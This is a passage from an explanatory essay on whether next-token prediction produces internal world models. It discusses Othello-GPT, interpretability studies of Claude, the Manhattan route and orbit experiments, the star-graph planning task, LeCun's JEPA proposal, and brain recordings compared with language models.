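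The researchers trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty. The network began with random parameters, and the data did not include the rules or any description of a board, such as the fact that C4 is next to B4. The researchers trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on part of a collection of about 140,000 games from human competitions.

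After training on random games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. The version trained on human games predicted illegal moves 5 percent of the time. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate on test games that included all four openings was still only 0.02 percent.

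They then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. As a network processes a sequence, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate program trained to predict some fact from these numbers. Here, the probe used the activations after a series of moves to predict whether each square was black, white or empty.

A successful probe doesn't prove much by itself, because the probe might compute the board from traces of the moves. So Li and colleagues also trained probes on a network with random parameters, whose activations still carry some information about the moves. At the seventh of eight layers, a two-layer probe had an error rate of 26.2 percent on the random network and 1.7 percent on the trained one. Its lowest error rate on the network trained on human games was 9.4 percent. A simpler linear probe, which can only take weighted sums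 of the activations, always had error rates above 20 percent, even on trained networks.

The probe shows that information about the board is present, but the network might not use it. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the activations partway through the calculation, until the probe read one chosen square differently, for example as black instead of white. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Without the change, the predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed. With the change, the average fell to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have seen those positions in training, so it must have been calculating legal moves from its representation of the board.

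Later work found a simpler format for that representation. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds if it classifies discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. The same calculation then works for both players. The earlier linear probes had failed only because they classified discs by colour, which shows that a probe's success can depend on the categories chosen. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models developed very similar representations of the board, and matched them to the real board with up to 99 percent accuracy.

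Like the octopus, Othello-GPT received only sequences of symbols, and it reconstructed a hidden structure that explained them. This contradicts the idea that training on form can only produce a list of which symbols tend to follow which, but it is consistent with Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. The move lists would be identical if the players used pegs and holes or rotated the board 180 degrees, so the network cannot learn which physical thing its "board" corresponds to. It also has no information about why anyone plays.

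### Rhymes and line breaks in Claude

Language models are far larger than Othello-GPT, and nobody has a complete list of the facts they might represent. Researchers at Anthropic have nevertheless traced a few calculations inside Claude. In the 2025 rhyme study mentioned earlier, the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", and Claude 3.5 Haiku ended the second with "rabbit". Representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

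Another Anthropic study from 2025 examined how Claude predicts line breaks in text with lines of a fixed width. Claude has to track how many characters the current line contains and whether the next word will fit. These numbers don't appear in the text, and tokens vary in length. Claude represents the count as a position on a curve that winds through six dimensions, and compares it with other quantities by rotating the curve. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that a separate internal feature for every possible count would be wasteful, while a single quantity that grows along the line would be too imprecise. He notes that predicting a line break is next-token prediction, yet the procedure looks nothing like a table of which token usually follows which.

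Both findings are evidence against the parrot description, at least as an account of how the model works. But in these cases Claude represents features of the text itself (its upcoming words and its layout). Representing what a text describes is harder, and the tests Othello-GPT passed may be too easy to reveal failures to do so.

### A map of Manhattan with impossible streets

Checking whether each predicted move is legal can make a system look much better than it is. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give an example based on Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns, and a move is legal if the column has room. Suppose each column can hold 1,000 discs. A program that has no representation of the board and picks a column at random will name a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

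Their stricter tests follow from the definition of a state. If two taxi routes reach the same corner and have the same destination, exactly the same directions can follow. If the routes reach different corners, some series of turns must be possible from one corner and impossible from the other. A system with a coherent map should get both cases right.

Vafa and colleagues tried this with Manhattan, which their map represents as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They used the start and end points of real taxi rides to generate routes between intersections, then trained networks on the compass directions for those routes. The networks never received a map. One trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest under randomly altered distances (a stand-in for traffic), and a third on random wandering. On trips that weren't in its training data, the network trained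 on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 percent of the time.

The table compares the three networks. "Same place" is how often a network allowed the same continuations after two routes to the same point. "Different places" is the share it got right of the turns that distinguish two points. For the last column, the researchers gave each direction a 10 percent chance of being replaced by a random legal one, then counted how often the network still completed a valid route.

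| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds current intersection | Same place | Different places | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random wandering | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The 100 percent for legal turns is rounded, and every network made some mistakes. Probes could read the taxi's location from all three networks, but two of the networks went wrong as soon as the taxi left the expected route. Vafa and colleagues also wrote a program to draw the map implied by a network's directions, interpreting the directions as favorably as possible. Even for the network trained on wandering, the program had to draw streets that ran in physically impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct directions at the same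 rate as the network's mistakes, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so a few mistakes on top of a good map wouldn't explain the impossible streets.

The differences between the networks seem as important to me as their shared failure would be misleading to stress alone.

A driver who always takes the shortest route never has to recover from a wrong turn, so training on such routes does little to make a network represent the streets they never use. Routes that wander cover all the streets. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied their tests to the two versions of Othello-GPT. The one trained on random games did well and coped with forced moves, while the one trained on human competition games failed both tests.

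Larger language models had similar trouble with a small logic puzzle about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues allowed exactly the same arrangements, it usually gave different answers about which further statements were possible, and scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency.

### Orbits without gravity

A network can also predict well from a correct but shallow description. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, a law that also applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

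The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters on the planets' positions, written as tokens. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. If the network already represented the quantities in Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough for it to learn this.

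Its force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for a formula that fit the predictions, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. When they ran the same search on predictions from a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law every time.

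The path of a light planet hardly depends on its mass, so positions alone can't reveal the force on it. The researchers addressed this objection by including two known forces from each test system, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and it failed too. A better objection is that the task never required Newton's law, because Kepler's ellipses predict these orbits just as well and training rewards only the prediction.

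The study's results on Othello are less clear than its summary suggests. Vafa and colleagues gave networks small invented tasks in which every board had an arbitrary label, and checked whether different games leading to the same board got the same answer. By this measure, a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) did no better after training on Othello than before. When it made mistakes about the board, it tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, which its original training had rewarded it less for telling apart. But when the task was to say which colour had more discs, the trained transformer was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for an untrained one. It had learned something useful about the board, even if it didn't rely on the board for every new task.

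In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit network's failure to its tokens. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so at the start of training the tokens for neighbouring positions were no more alike than any other two. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the network's map of space was so blurred that a circular orbit became a scattered cloud. Without reliable distances, the network could hardly represent a law that depends on distance.

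Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with ordinary numbers and added noise to the training data, so that the network learned to cope with its own small errors. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. To get Newton's law, they also had to limit how much of the past the network could use. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

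where the acceleration comes from gravity at the current position. The calculation needs only the last two positions. A network with a long record of the orbit can fit a curve to it and extend the curve, but one that has only the most recent positions does better to calculate the force. With this restriction, Liu and colleagues report, the network's internal representations did contain Newtonian forces.

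So the failure wasn't inherent in predicting what comes next. But the researchers chose restrictions to suit the law they wanted, and nobody could do that in advance for everything described in a library. A short memory would also seriously handicap a language model.

### From toy worlds to language models

Language models have an advantage over the orbit network because their training text states Newton's law outright, but they won't necessarily apply it. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force at 10 of them, without saying that those 10 numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other moments were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and these models are now more than a year old. It also measured whether they would recognise the law unprompted, which is harder than using it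 when asked.

A more direct test is to describe a situation and an action, and ask a language model what happens next. *From Word to World* (2025) does this with text-based simulated environments. In SciWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the next state correctly 57 percent of the time, and 73 percent after three examples. Open models trained on records of actions and their results reached 98 percent. In WebShop, a simulated online shop with far more varied pages, models given examples in the prompt reached only the mid-50s.

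*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that training on general text may give a model implicit knowledge of how actions change the world, and that training on records of interaction improves this knowledge. A model can learn from both kinds of data by next-token prediction, although Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, wants systems to predict in an abstract space instead. In these experiments, much of the difference in results came from the choice of data.

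Prediction has therefore produced working models of a hidden state, such as a board position, when that state determines what can come next and the training data cover it in many different ways. It has not reliably produced a single consistent map from data that follow only a few routes, or a deeper law when a shallower description predicts equally well. Human writing resembles both kinds of data. It is enormously varied, but people write for a purpose, just as competition players move to win, and they leave out what every reader already knows. A model trained on it would probably represent often-described situations well but have gaps in its grasp of those rarely described, and its fluent output would make these gaps hard to spot.

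## The star graph: a simple planning task that next-token training fails

Yann LeCun's best-known objection to language models is the complaint mentioned earlier, that small errors compound as a model writes. Suppose each token has a probability e of being wrong. The probability that a run of n tokens contains no errors is then

P(no errors) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 percent per token, a 1,000-token answer has about a 0.004 percent chance of containing no errors. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, the chance is about 37 percent, but it falls to about 0.005 percent if the answer is ten times longer. On this argument, a system that writes one token at a time will eventually make an error.

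The formula assumes that every token is equally likely to be wrong, independently of the others. Suppose instead that a model gets one answer in a hundred wrong from start to finish and all the others right. Its error rate per token is still 1 percent, but 99 percent of its answers are perfect. Real models probably fall between these two cases, because a few tokens (such as the choice of method in a proof) are much harder than the rest. Most writing also has no single right next token, so a model can choose a different word than a person would without making an error.

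The formula also assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Suppose it goes wrong at 1 percent of tokens, but then has a 10 percent chance at each later token of noticing and fixing the mistake. The probability that it is on track settles at 10/11, or about 91 percent, however long the text gets. This requires a model that can recognise and undo its mistakes. *World Models* (2026) reports that language models become substantially less accurate at simulating the results of a series of actions as the series gets longer. In a simulation, the model works from its own earlier predictions, so it gets no outside feedback to alert it to a mistake.

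Compounding errors are therefore a serious problem for some tasks but not a general limit on language models. The argument also assumes that training has produced a good predictor of each token. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle for which training fails to produce one.

### A path that is easy to find backwards

In the puzzle, several paths lead out from a centre, and the model has to write down the one that ends at a given goal. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three paths:

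```
4 → 8 → 2 → 7
4 → 9 → 1 → 3
4 → 5 → 10 → 6
```

The model gets this drawing as a shuffled list of its nine connections (2→7, 4→5, 1→3, 10→6, 4→9, 8→2, 5→10, 9→1, 4→8) and has to find the path from 4 to 7. The answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. An easy way to find it is to start at 7, trace the connections back through 2 and 8 to 4, and then write the path in reverse.

Under teacher forcing, the model has the true answer so far whenever it predicts the next node.

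| True answer so far | Next node | What the model needs to work out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | Which of 8, 9 and 5 eventually leads to 7 |
| 4, 8 | 2 | Which connection starts with 8 |
| 4, 8, 2 | 7 | Which connection starts with 2 |

Only the first prediction requires planning. For the others, the model can look up the previous node in the list. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer.

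The look-up is simple, so they expect the model to learn it early. After that, the later nodes contribute almost no loss, and the model learns almost nothing more from them. It still has to learn to choose the first node, which requires several steps in a row. If any step is wrong, the result is no better than a guess, so training can't reward partial progress. If each of five steps has ten candidate operations, for example, the model has 100,000 combinations to search. More training data wouldn't help, because the look-up would predict the later nodes in the new examples too.

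Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three networks on 200,000 of these puzzles: a small transformer that started from random parameters; GPT-2 Large, which had already trained on web text; and Mamba, which has a different architecture. The test puzzles had the same number and length of paths as the training puzzles. The table shows the percentage of puzzles each network solved when each path had five nodes, including the centre. The last two columns show GPT-2 Large after two changes to the training.

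| Paths | Random guess | Small transformer | GPT-2 Large | Mamba | GPT-2 Large, no answer shown | GPT-2 Large, answer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 48.5 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 20 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With up to ten paths, all three networks did about as well as picking a path at random. With twenty, they had trouble fitting even the training data. To see what the networks had learned, the researchers supplied a random first node. The networks then followed that path to its end at least 95 percent of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. When given the correct first node, the small transformer made few mistakes even on paths of forty nodes. So the networks failed at the first choice, and compounding errors contributed little.

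In the "no answer shown" version, the researchers replaced the true answer so far with identical filler tokens. This made the look-up impossible, so the model had to predict the whole path from the puzzle alone. GPT-2 Large learned the later nodes first, as it would if it were working back from the goal, but it failed on paths of twenty nodes. The small transformer solved only the simplest puzzles this way, and Mamba solved none.

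Reversing the answer was more reliable. The model then had to write 7, 2, 8, 4, and since only one connection leads into each node, the look-up gives the right answer at every step. This is still ordinary next-token training with teacher forcing, so the failure depends on the order of the answer in the training text.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that training on fiction causes the same problem. An author plans a twist before writing the events leading up to it, but a model can predict the twist from those events without learning to plan it. They didn't test this on stories, though the same research group later tested creativity on simpler tasks. Claude's planned rhymes suggest that a model trained on ordinary text can learn at least some ability to look ahead.

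### Repairs and disputes

Multi-token prediction is a less drastic repair than hiding the answer. The network has extra outputs, so from the same text it predicts the next token, the one after that, and perhaps several more. To generate text, it uses only the first output and still writes one token at a time. In the star puzzle, the second output must predict a node two steps from the centre without being given the node in between.

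Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested multi-token prediction on puzzles with two paths of five nodes. With 500,000 training puzzles, a network that predicted two tokens solved every puzzle, while next-token training stayed at 50 percent however much data they used. They also analysed a simplified two-layer network mathematically and found that the extra output trains the first layer to find the goal, so the second layer only has to find the node that leads to it.

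Multi-token training does more than block the look-up. On a tree that branches at every node, where the previous node never determines the next one, models did learn with next-token training, but they did better with multi-token training in most settings. Multi-token training also helped with a logic problem called 3-SAT, in which the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Accuracy rose from 10 percent with next-token training to 87 percent when the network predicted seven tokens. On an arithmetic game called Countdown, accuracy rose only from 60 to 65 percent.

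Multi-token prediction uses the same text as next-token prediction, and DeepSeek-V3, a large language model from 2024, was trained with it. If planning turns out to require multi-token prediction, the critics will have been right about predicting one token at a time, but not about learning from text in general. Diffusion language models, which can fill in hidden tokens in different orders, can also learn the task. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy for them, although some training runs got stuck.

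Frydenlund doubts that the look-up fully explains the failure. In the 2024 study, a model that had to predict only the first node still failed, even though it had no later nodes to look up. So the look-up only uses up the training signal from the later nodes, and it is unclear why the first choice is so hard to learn without that signal. Part of the reason may be how the puzzle presents the graph. When Frydenlund kept each path's connections together and put the question before the graph, ordinary next-token training succeeded in every run. But this layout also let the model find the first node by counting back a fixed number of positions from the goal, which weakens the result.

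*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) gives better evidence. Its experiments kept the connections shuffled but randomly hid or replaced parts of the true answer during training. The model sometimes had to predict a node without being given the one before it, which gave it practice on shorter versions of the full problem. Small networks learned the task this way, though they struggled as the graphs grew. Frydenlund concludes that the original claim against next-token prediction is "unfounded, or at least extremely limited".

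"Extremely limited" seems closer to the truth. Next-token training fails on the original puzzle, as both researchers found, but small changes to the training or the puzzle can fix it. Bachmann and Nagarajan had warned that such workarounds might exist and that they hadn't tested very large models. But someone has to notice that a task needs a workaround, and no one can inspect every task hidden in trillions of tokens.

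Larger models can look further ahead, but not by much. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained models to give only the first node, with no written working, and counted anything detectably better than chance as success. A small transformer managed paths with three nodes after the centre and failed at four. This agrees with Bachmann and Nagarajan's result, since their shortest paths had four. GPT-4o reached five after further training on the puzzle. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning switched off, reached seven when the prompt included examples.

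Models trained directly on six-node paths never beat chance, but some models trained on five-node paths could solve paths of up to eight nodes. Discovering the method seems harder than carrying it out. Models trained instead to write out the path backwards before answering solved twenty-node paths, the longest in the study, after only 20 training updates.

### Why writing out the steps helps

A mathematical result gives a reason to expect written steps to make such a difference. Malach (2023) proves in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* that even a very simple next-token predictor can learn to approximate any function that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can compute efficiently, if it is trained on suitable texts for that function. The predictor can be linear, which means it scores each possible next token by a weighted sum of its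 inputs.

On its own, a linear predictor can't even tell whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. No weighted sum is high for (1, 0) and (0, 1) but low for both (0, 0) and (1, 1). It can do this if it writes two intermediate tokens first:

1. Write a = 1 if x + y is at least 1, otherwise 0.
2. Write b = 1 if x + y is at least 2, otherwise 0.
3. Answer 1 if a − b is at least 1, otherwise 0.

If both inputs are 1, then a and b are both 1 and the answer is 0. If only one input is 1, then a is 1, b is 0 and the answer is 1. Each step is linear, but the model has to output a definite token before the next step, so the sequence can compute something that no single step could. Longer chains of such steps can run any efficient program.

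Teacher forcing, which caused the trouble in the star puzzle, is an advantage here. It gives the model the correct intermediate results, so the model can learn each easy step separately instead of discovering the whole chain at once. Malach also shows that an error below ε/T on each step is enough to keep the chance of any error over T steps below ε. For 1,000 steps and a total error of 1 percent, that is 0.001 percent per step. Under the theorem, enough examples will achieve this accuracy, provided that a predictor of the chosen kind can fit the training texts perfectly. Compounding errors then increase the amount of training data required, but they don't make long computations impossible.

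Malach tested the idea with a fairly simple 775-million-parameter network without attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different tokens. After training on worked examples, the network multiplied four-digit numbers about as well as a transformer with 7 billion parameters.

The theorem guarantees only that suitable training texts exist. *On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality* (2025), which restates the result, likewise uses training sequences that encode the steps of the computation. Nobody could write such texts for a problem nobody knows how to solve, and even for familiar problems people leave out steps that seem obvious. Malach uses the term "length complexity" for the number of intermediate tokens a task requires, and notes that supplying them can be impractical.

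Bachmann and Nagarajan's result is compatible with Malach's. The star puzzle requires a chain of steps (7, 2, 8) before the first real choice, and the original training text omits those steps. Both results imply that next-token training works well when the text includes the reasoning and can fail when it gives only the conclusion. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers partly makes up for missing steps, because it trains the model on chains of thought that the model generated. But the model must occasionally succeed by chance before there is any success to reinforce.

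### How long a task current models can complete

Language models can complete some long tasks, though they would be useless for them if errors compounded as fast as the simple formula implies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR added an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

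These figures are uncertain. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the January estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. It also says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current set of tasks has too few long ones. Models still fail half the time on tasks of the estimated length. The tasks are mostly software work with clear criteria for success, so the results may not carry over to messier jobs.

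They still show that the formula predicts little without a value for e. Suppose a task takes a model 100,000 tokens. If the model could never recover from an error, a 50 percent success rate would require fewer than about one error per 140,000 tokens. Either fatal errors have become that rare, or the models repair many of their mistakes. We can't tell which from the horizons alone, but a model that writes software can run its code, read the error message and try again. The models have also had post-training, so their results don't show what next-token training would achieve by itself.

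### LeCun's alternative

LeCun wants to replace token prediction with a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One part of the system summarises an observation, such as a few seconds of video, as a list of numbers. Another part predicts the list for the next observation, taking into account any action the system performs. Because the system doesn't have to predict every pixel, it can ignore details such as exactly how leaves move in the wind. To plan, it can predict the results of several possible actions before choosing one.

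LeCun defended this approach in a debate with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, reported by The Decoder. Brown compared next-token prediction to evolution, in which a simple rule (leave more offspring) produced very complex organisms. He pointed out that language models can solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that weren't in their training data, and said he saw no sign that progress was levelling off. LeCun answered that token prediction suits language because a vocabulary is finite, so a model can give every option a probability. The possible next moments of a video can't be listed this way, and he said that twenty years of attempts to learn about the world by predicting pixels had failed. He added that no robot can yet clear a dinner table.

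They were mostly arguing about different abilities. An Olympiad problem is fully stated in text, while clearing a table requires knowledge that people rarely write down. Brown's example counts against the idea that language models can't reason, and LeCun's counts against the idea that text is enough to learn everything a person can do. But LeCun has continued to make the broader claim. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he said in an April 2026 lecture that systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart".

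The evidence for his alternative is still narrow. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes the summary of V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of internet video and a small amount of robot data. The model scored 77.3 percent on a test of recognising motions and a record 39.7 percent on a test of anticipating what a person would do next in a kitchen. These results show that the method can learn useful things from video, but not that it leads to general intelligence. For some tests, the researchers also combined V-JEPA 2 with a large language model.

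Dubois (2026) argues in *From Tokens to States* that the two approaches aren't really opposed, because a language model is a special case of a world model. A world model consists of possible states, possible actions and a rule for how actions change the state. For a language model, Dubois takes the state to be the text so far, the action to be choosing a token, and the rule to be that the chosen token is added to the end of the text.

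This is formally correct but proves very little. A program that typed random letters would fit the same description, since it also adds each letter to the end of the text. The rule contains no knowledge, and any knowledge of the world in the model affects only which token it chooses. Dubois relies on experiments such as Othello-GPT to show that this knowledge can include a world model in the stronger sense. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) accepts that language models may approximate one in narrow, familiar areas, but calls the resulting behaviour fragile and not guaranteed.

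Dubois more usefully suggests that researchers can move gradually from next-token prediction to JEPA. They can start with multi-token prediction, then train a model to predict a summary of the text to come, and then its own next internal state. All three steps can use ordinary text. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* describes another way to narrow the gap by changing the order of the training sequence. A next-token predictor learns what actions do if the sequence gives a situation, an action and then the result, but it learns which action to take if the action comes last.

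The final step to JEPA is harder, because the system has to learn from recordings that show what it observed, what it did and what happened next. Dubois estimates that about a billion such examples are available, compared with some ten trillion tokens of internet text. V-JEPA 2 avoided this shortage by learning mostly from video that doesn't record actions, but a video of a cup falling doesn't always show whether someone pushed it.

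## Brain recordings from people listening to a podcast: whether the brain predicts words too

LeCun's system learns by predicting what it will observe next. An influential theory in neuroscience, called predictive processing or predictive coding, holds that the brain also constantly predicts its sensory input and learns from its errors. If the theory is right, next-token prediction resembles human learning more than its critics suppose. Language is well suited to testing this because researchers can give a person and a model the same words and compare the person's brain activity with the model's internal activity.

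### Predictive processing

Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published the best-known version in 1999, as a model of vision. The brain's visual areas form a rough hierarchy. Lower areas respond to small details, such as an edge at one spot, and higher areas respond to larger patterns. Nerve fibres run between them in both directions. In Rao and Ballard's model, the downward fibres carry a prediction of what the lower area should be detecting, and the upward fibres carry only the difference between that prediction and what it does detect. In simplified form, for one pair of areas,

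error = x − W × r

where x is the activity of the lower area, r is the higher area's current estimate of what is there, and W is the strength of the connections that turn the estimate into a prediction. Suppose W is 2, r is 3 and x is 8. The prediction is 6 and the error is 2, and the higher area can remove the error by raising its estimate to 4. Such changes take a fraction of a second and correspond to seeing. The connections change much more slowly, over many images, and this corresponds to learning.

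After training on photographs of natural scenes, the model reproduced an odd feature of real visual cells, some of which respond strongly to a short bar but weakly to a long one. Edges in natural scenes usually continue, so the higher level predicts long bars better than short ones, and short bars leave more error to pass on.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark made much broader claims. Friston proposed that perception, learning and action all reduce one quantity, which is roughly how surprising an animal's sensory input is over the long run. The animal can reduce it by correcting its estimate of the world or by acting to make the world match its prediction. Clark argued in 2013 that a single account based on prediction might explain perception, action and thought.

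There is good evidence that expectations change how the brain responds to what it hears. In *Prediction Errors but Not Sharpened Signals Simulate Multivoxel fMRI Patterns*, 21 people read text and then heard distorted speech. Clearer sound and matching text both helped them recognise the words. In one speech area of the brain, clearer sound increased the information about the speech when the text was neutral. But matching text reduced that information when the sound was fairly clear. A system would show this pattern if it passed on only what it had failed to predict.

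It is less certain that brain areas exchange only predictions and errors. *Evidence for causal top-down frontal contributions to predictive processes in speech perception* considers a rival account in which frontal areas don't pass on their expectation, but send a stop signal once the sound matches it. That account explains some of the same data, though not the stronger frontal-to-temporal connections that the researchers found in a group of patients. And even a brain that predicts constantly might not learn mainly by predicting. Antonello (2026) writes in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* that how the brain learns is perhaps the most important open question in neuroscience.

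### Nine patients and a story about monkeys

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues looked for word prediction in nine people with epilepsy (*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, 2022). Doctors had placed electrodes on the surface of the patients' brains for medical reasons, which allowed far more precise recordings than sensors outside the skull. The patients listened to a 30-minute story from the radio programme *This American Life* without being asked to predict anything.

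A separate group of people guessed the story's words one at a time in the experiment mentioned earlier, where GPT-2 did somewhat better than they did. GPT-2 and the guessers mostly did well on the same words. The correlation between the share of people who guessed a word and GPT-2's prediction score for it was 0.79, though it fell to 0.46 when GPT-2 received only two words of context. For example, after a sentence about a man who threw down cookies to entice something, both predicted "monkeys", and GPT-2 gave it a probability of 0.82. Some of this agreement comes from the text, since any competent predictor would find that word easy.

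To study the brain signals, the researchers converted each word into an embedding, a list of numbers in which words with similar uses get similar lists. They then fitted a formula for each electrode:

signal at time t ≈ w₁(t) × x₁ + w₂(t) × x₂ + … + w₅₀(t) × x₅₀

The x values are the word's 50 numbers, and t is the time relative to the start of the word. The researchers fitted the weights w on 90 percent of the words, used them to predict the signal for the other 10 percent, and measured the correlation with the real signal. They repeated this at 161 time points, from two seconds before the start of each word to two seconds after it. A positive correlation at half a second before the start means the brain signal is already related to the upcoming word.

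The formula worked for 160 electrodes in the left hemisphere. The correlation peaked 150 to 200 milliseconds after a word began, but it was already above chance 800 milliseconds before the word began. Goldstein and colleagues also looked at words that weren't among GPT-2's top five predictions. Before such a word, the signal matched GPT-2's incorrect prediction, and afterwards it matched the word the patient had heard.

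The recordings also showed a surprise signal. Surprisal is the loss on a single word. "Monkeys" had a surprisal of about 0.3 bits, and a word with a probability of 1 percent would have 6.6 bits. Brain activity before a word was higher when GPT-2 was confident about what came next. About 400 milliseconds after the word began, activity was higher when the word's surprisal was high.

Ordinary embeddings give a word the same numbers wherever it occurs, although "shot" means different things in a bar and on a basketball court. GPT-2's internal activations for a word also depend on the preceding text. When the researchers used these activations instead, the formula worked for 208 electrodes in the left hemisphere, including 71 where ordinary embeddings had failed. Averaging the activations over every use of a word removed the advantage.

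Goldstein and colleagues concluded that brains and language models both predict the next word, compare the prediction with the word that arrives, and represent words in context. They didn't claim that the two do this in the same way. They called transformers biologically infeasible because transformers process words in parallel, while the brain largely processes them one at a time. They also wrote that language models can't think and "simply echo the statistics of their input". They left open whether the brain uses its predictions to learn language. The patients were adults who already knew English, so the recordings could show at most that the patients predicted words while listening.

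### Why a good fit may not mean a shared objective

A year earlier, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues had compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. The largest version of GPT-2 did best, and on one dataset it accounted for 100 percent of the explainable variance, the part of the signal that isn't noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to fit the recordings better. The researchers took this as evidence that prediction fundamentally shapes how people understand language.

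Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, analysed brain scans of 304 people listening to short stories. A model fitted the scans better when it included information about upcoming words. Frontal areas seemed to predict further ahead than lower-level areas, which is consistent with a hierarchy of predictions.

Both arguments rely on inferring the brain's objective from how well a model fits its activity. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, tested that inference with brain scans of five people who each listened to about five hours of stories. They measured how well 97 representations of language, taken from various models, fitted the scans. A representation's fit had a correlation of 0.85 with how well it predicted the next word, which agrees with Schrimpf's result. But fit had a correlation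 of 0.86 with how useful the representation was for reconstructing the others, a measure of general usefulness.

As a deliberately implausible comparison, they then scored each representation by how well it could reproduce the internal states of an English-to-German translation program. These scores had a correlation of 0.78 with brain fit. If such a correlation showed that the brain predicts words, this one would show that the listeners' brains were translating the stories into German, a language none of them spoke fluently. A better explanation is that prediction, translation and listening all require information about grammar, topic and meaning, so a representation that is good for one is usually good for the others.

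Antonello and Huth also compared the layers of a small GPT-2. The last of its twelve layers is the best at predicting the next word, but the ninth matched the brain recordings better, and the last layer explained nothing that the ninth didn't. If some brain area predicted the next word, the last layer should explain something extra there. The result isn't conclusive, because brain scans are slow and coarse, and the brain might predict ideas instead of particular words. Antonello and Huth agree that predicting ideas is plausible, but they ask supporters of that view to say what result would count against it.

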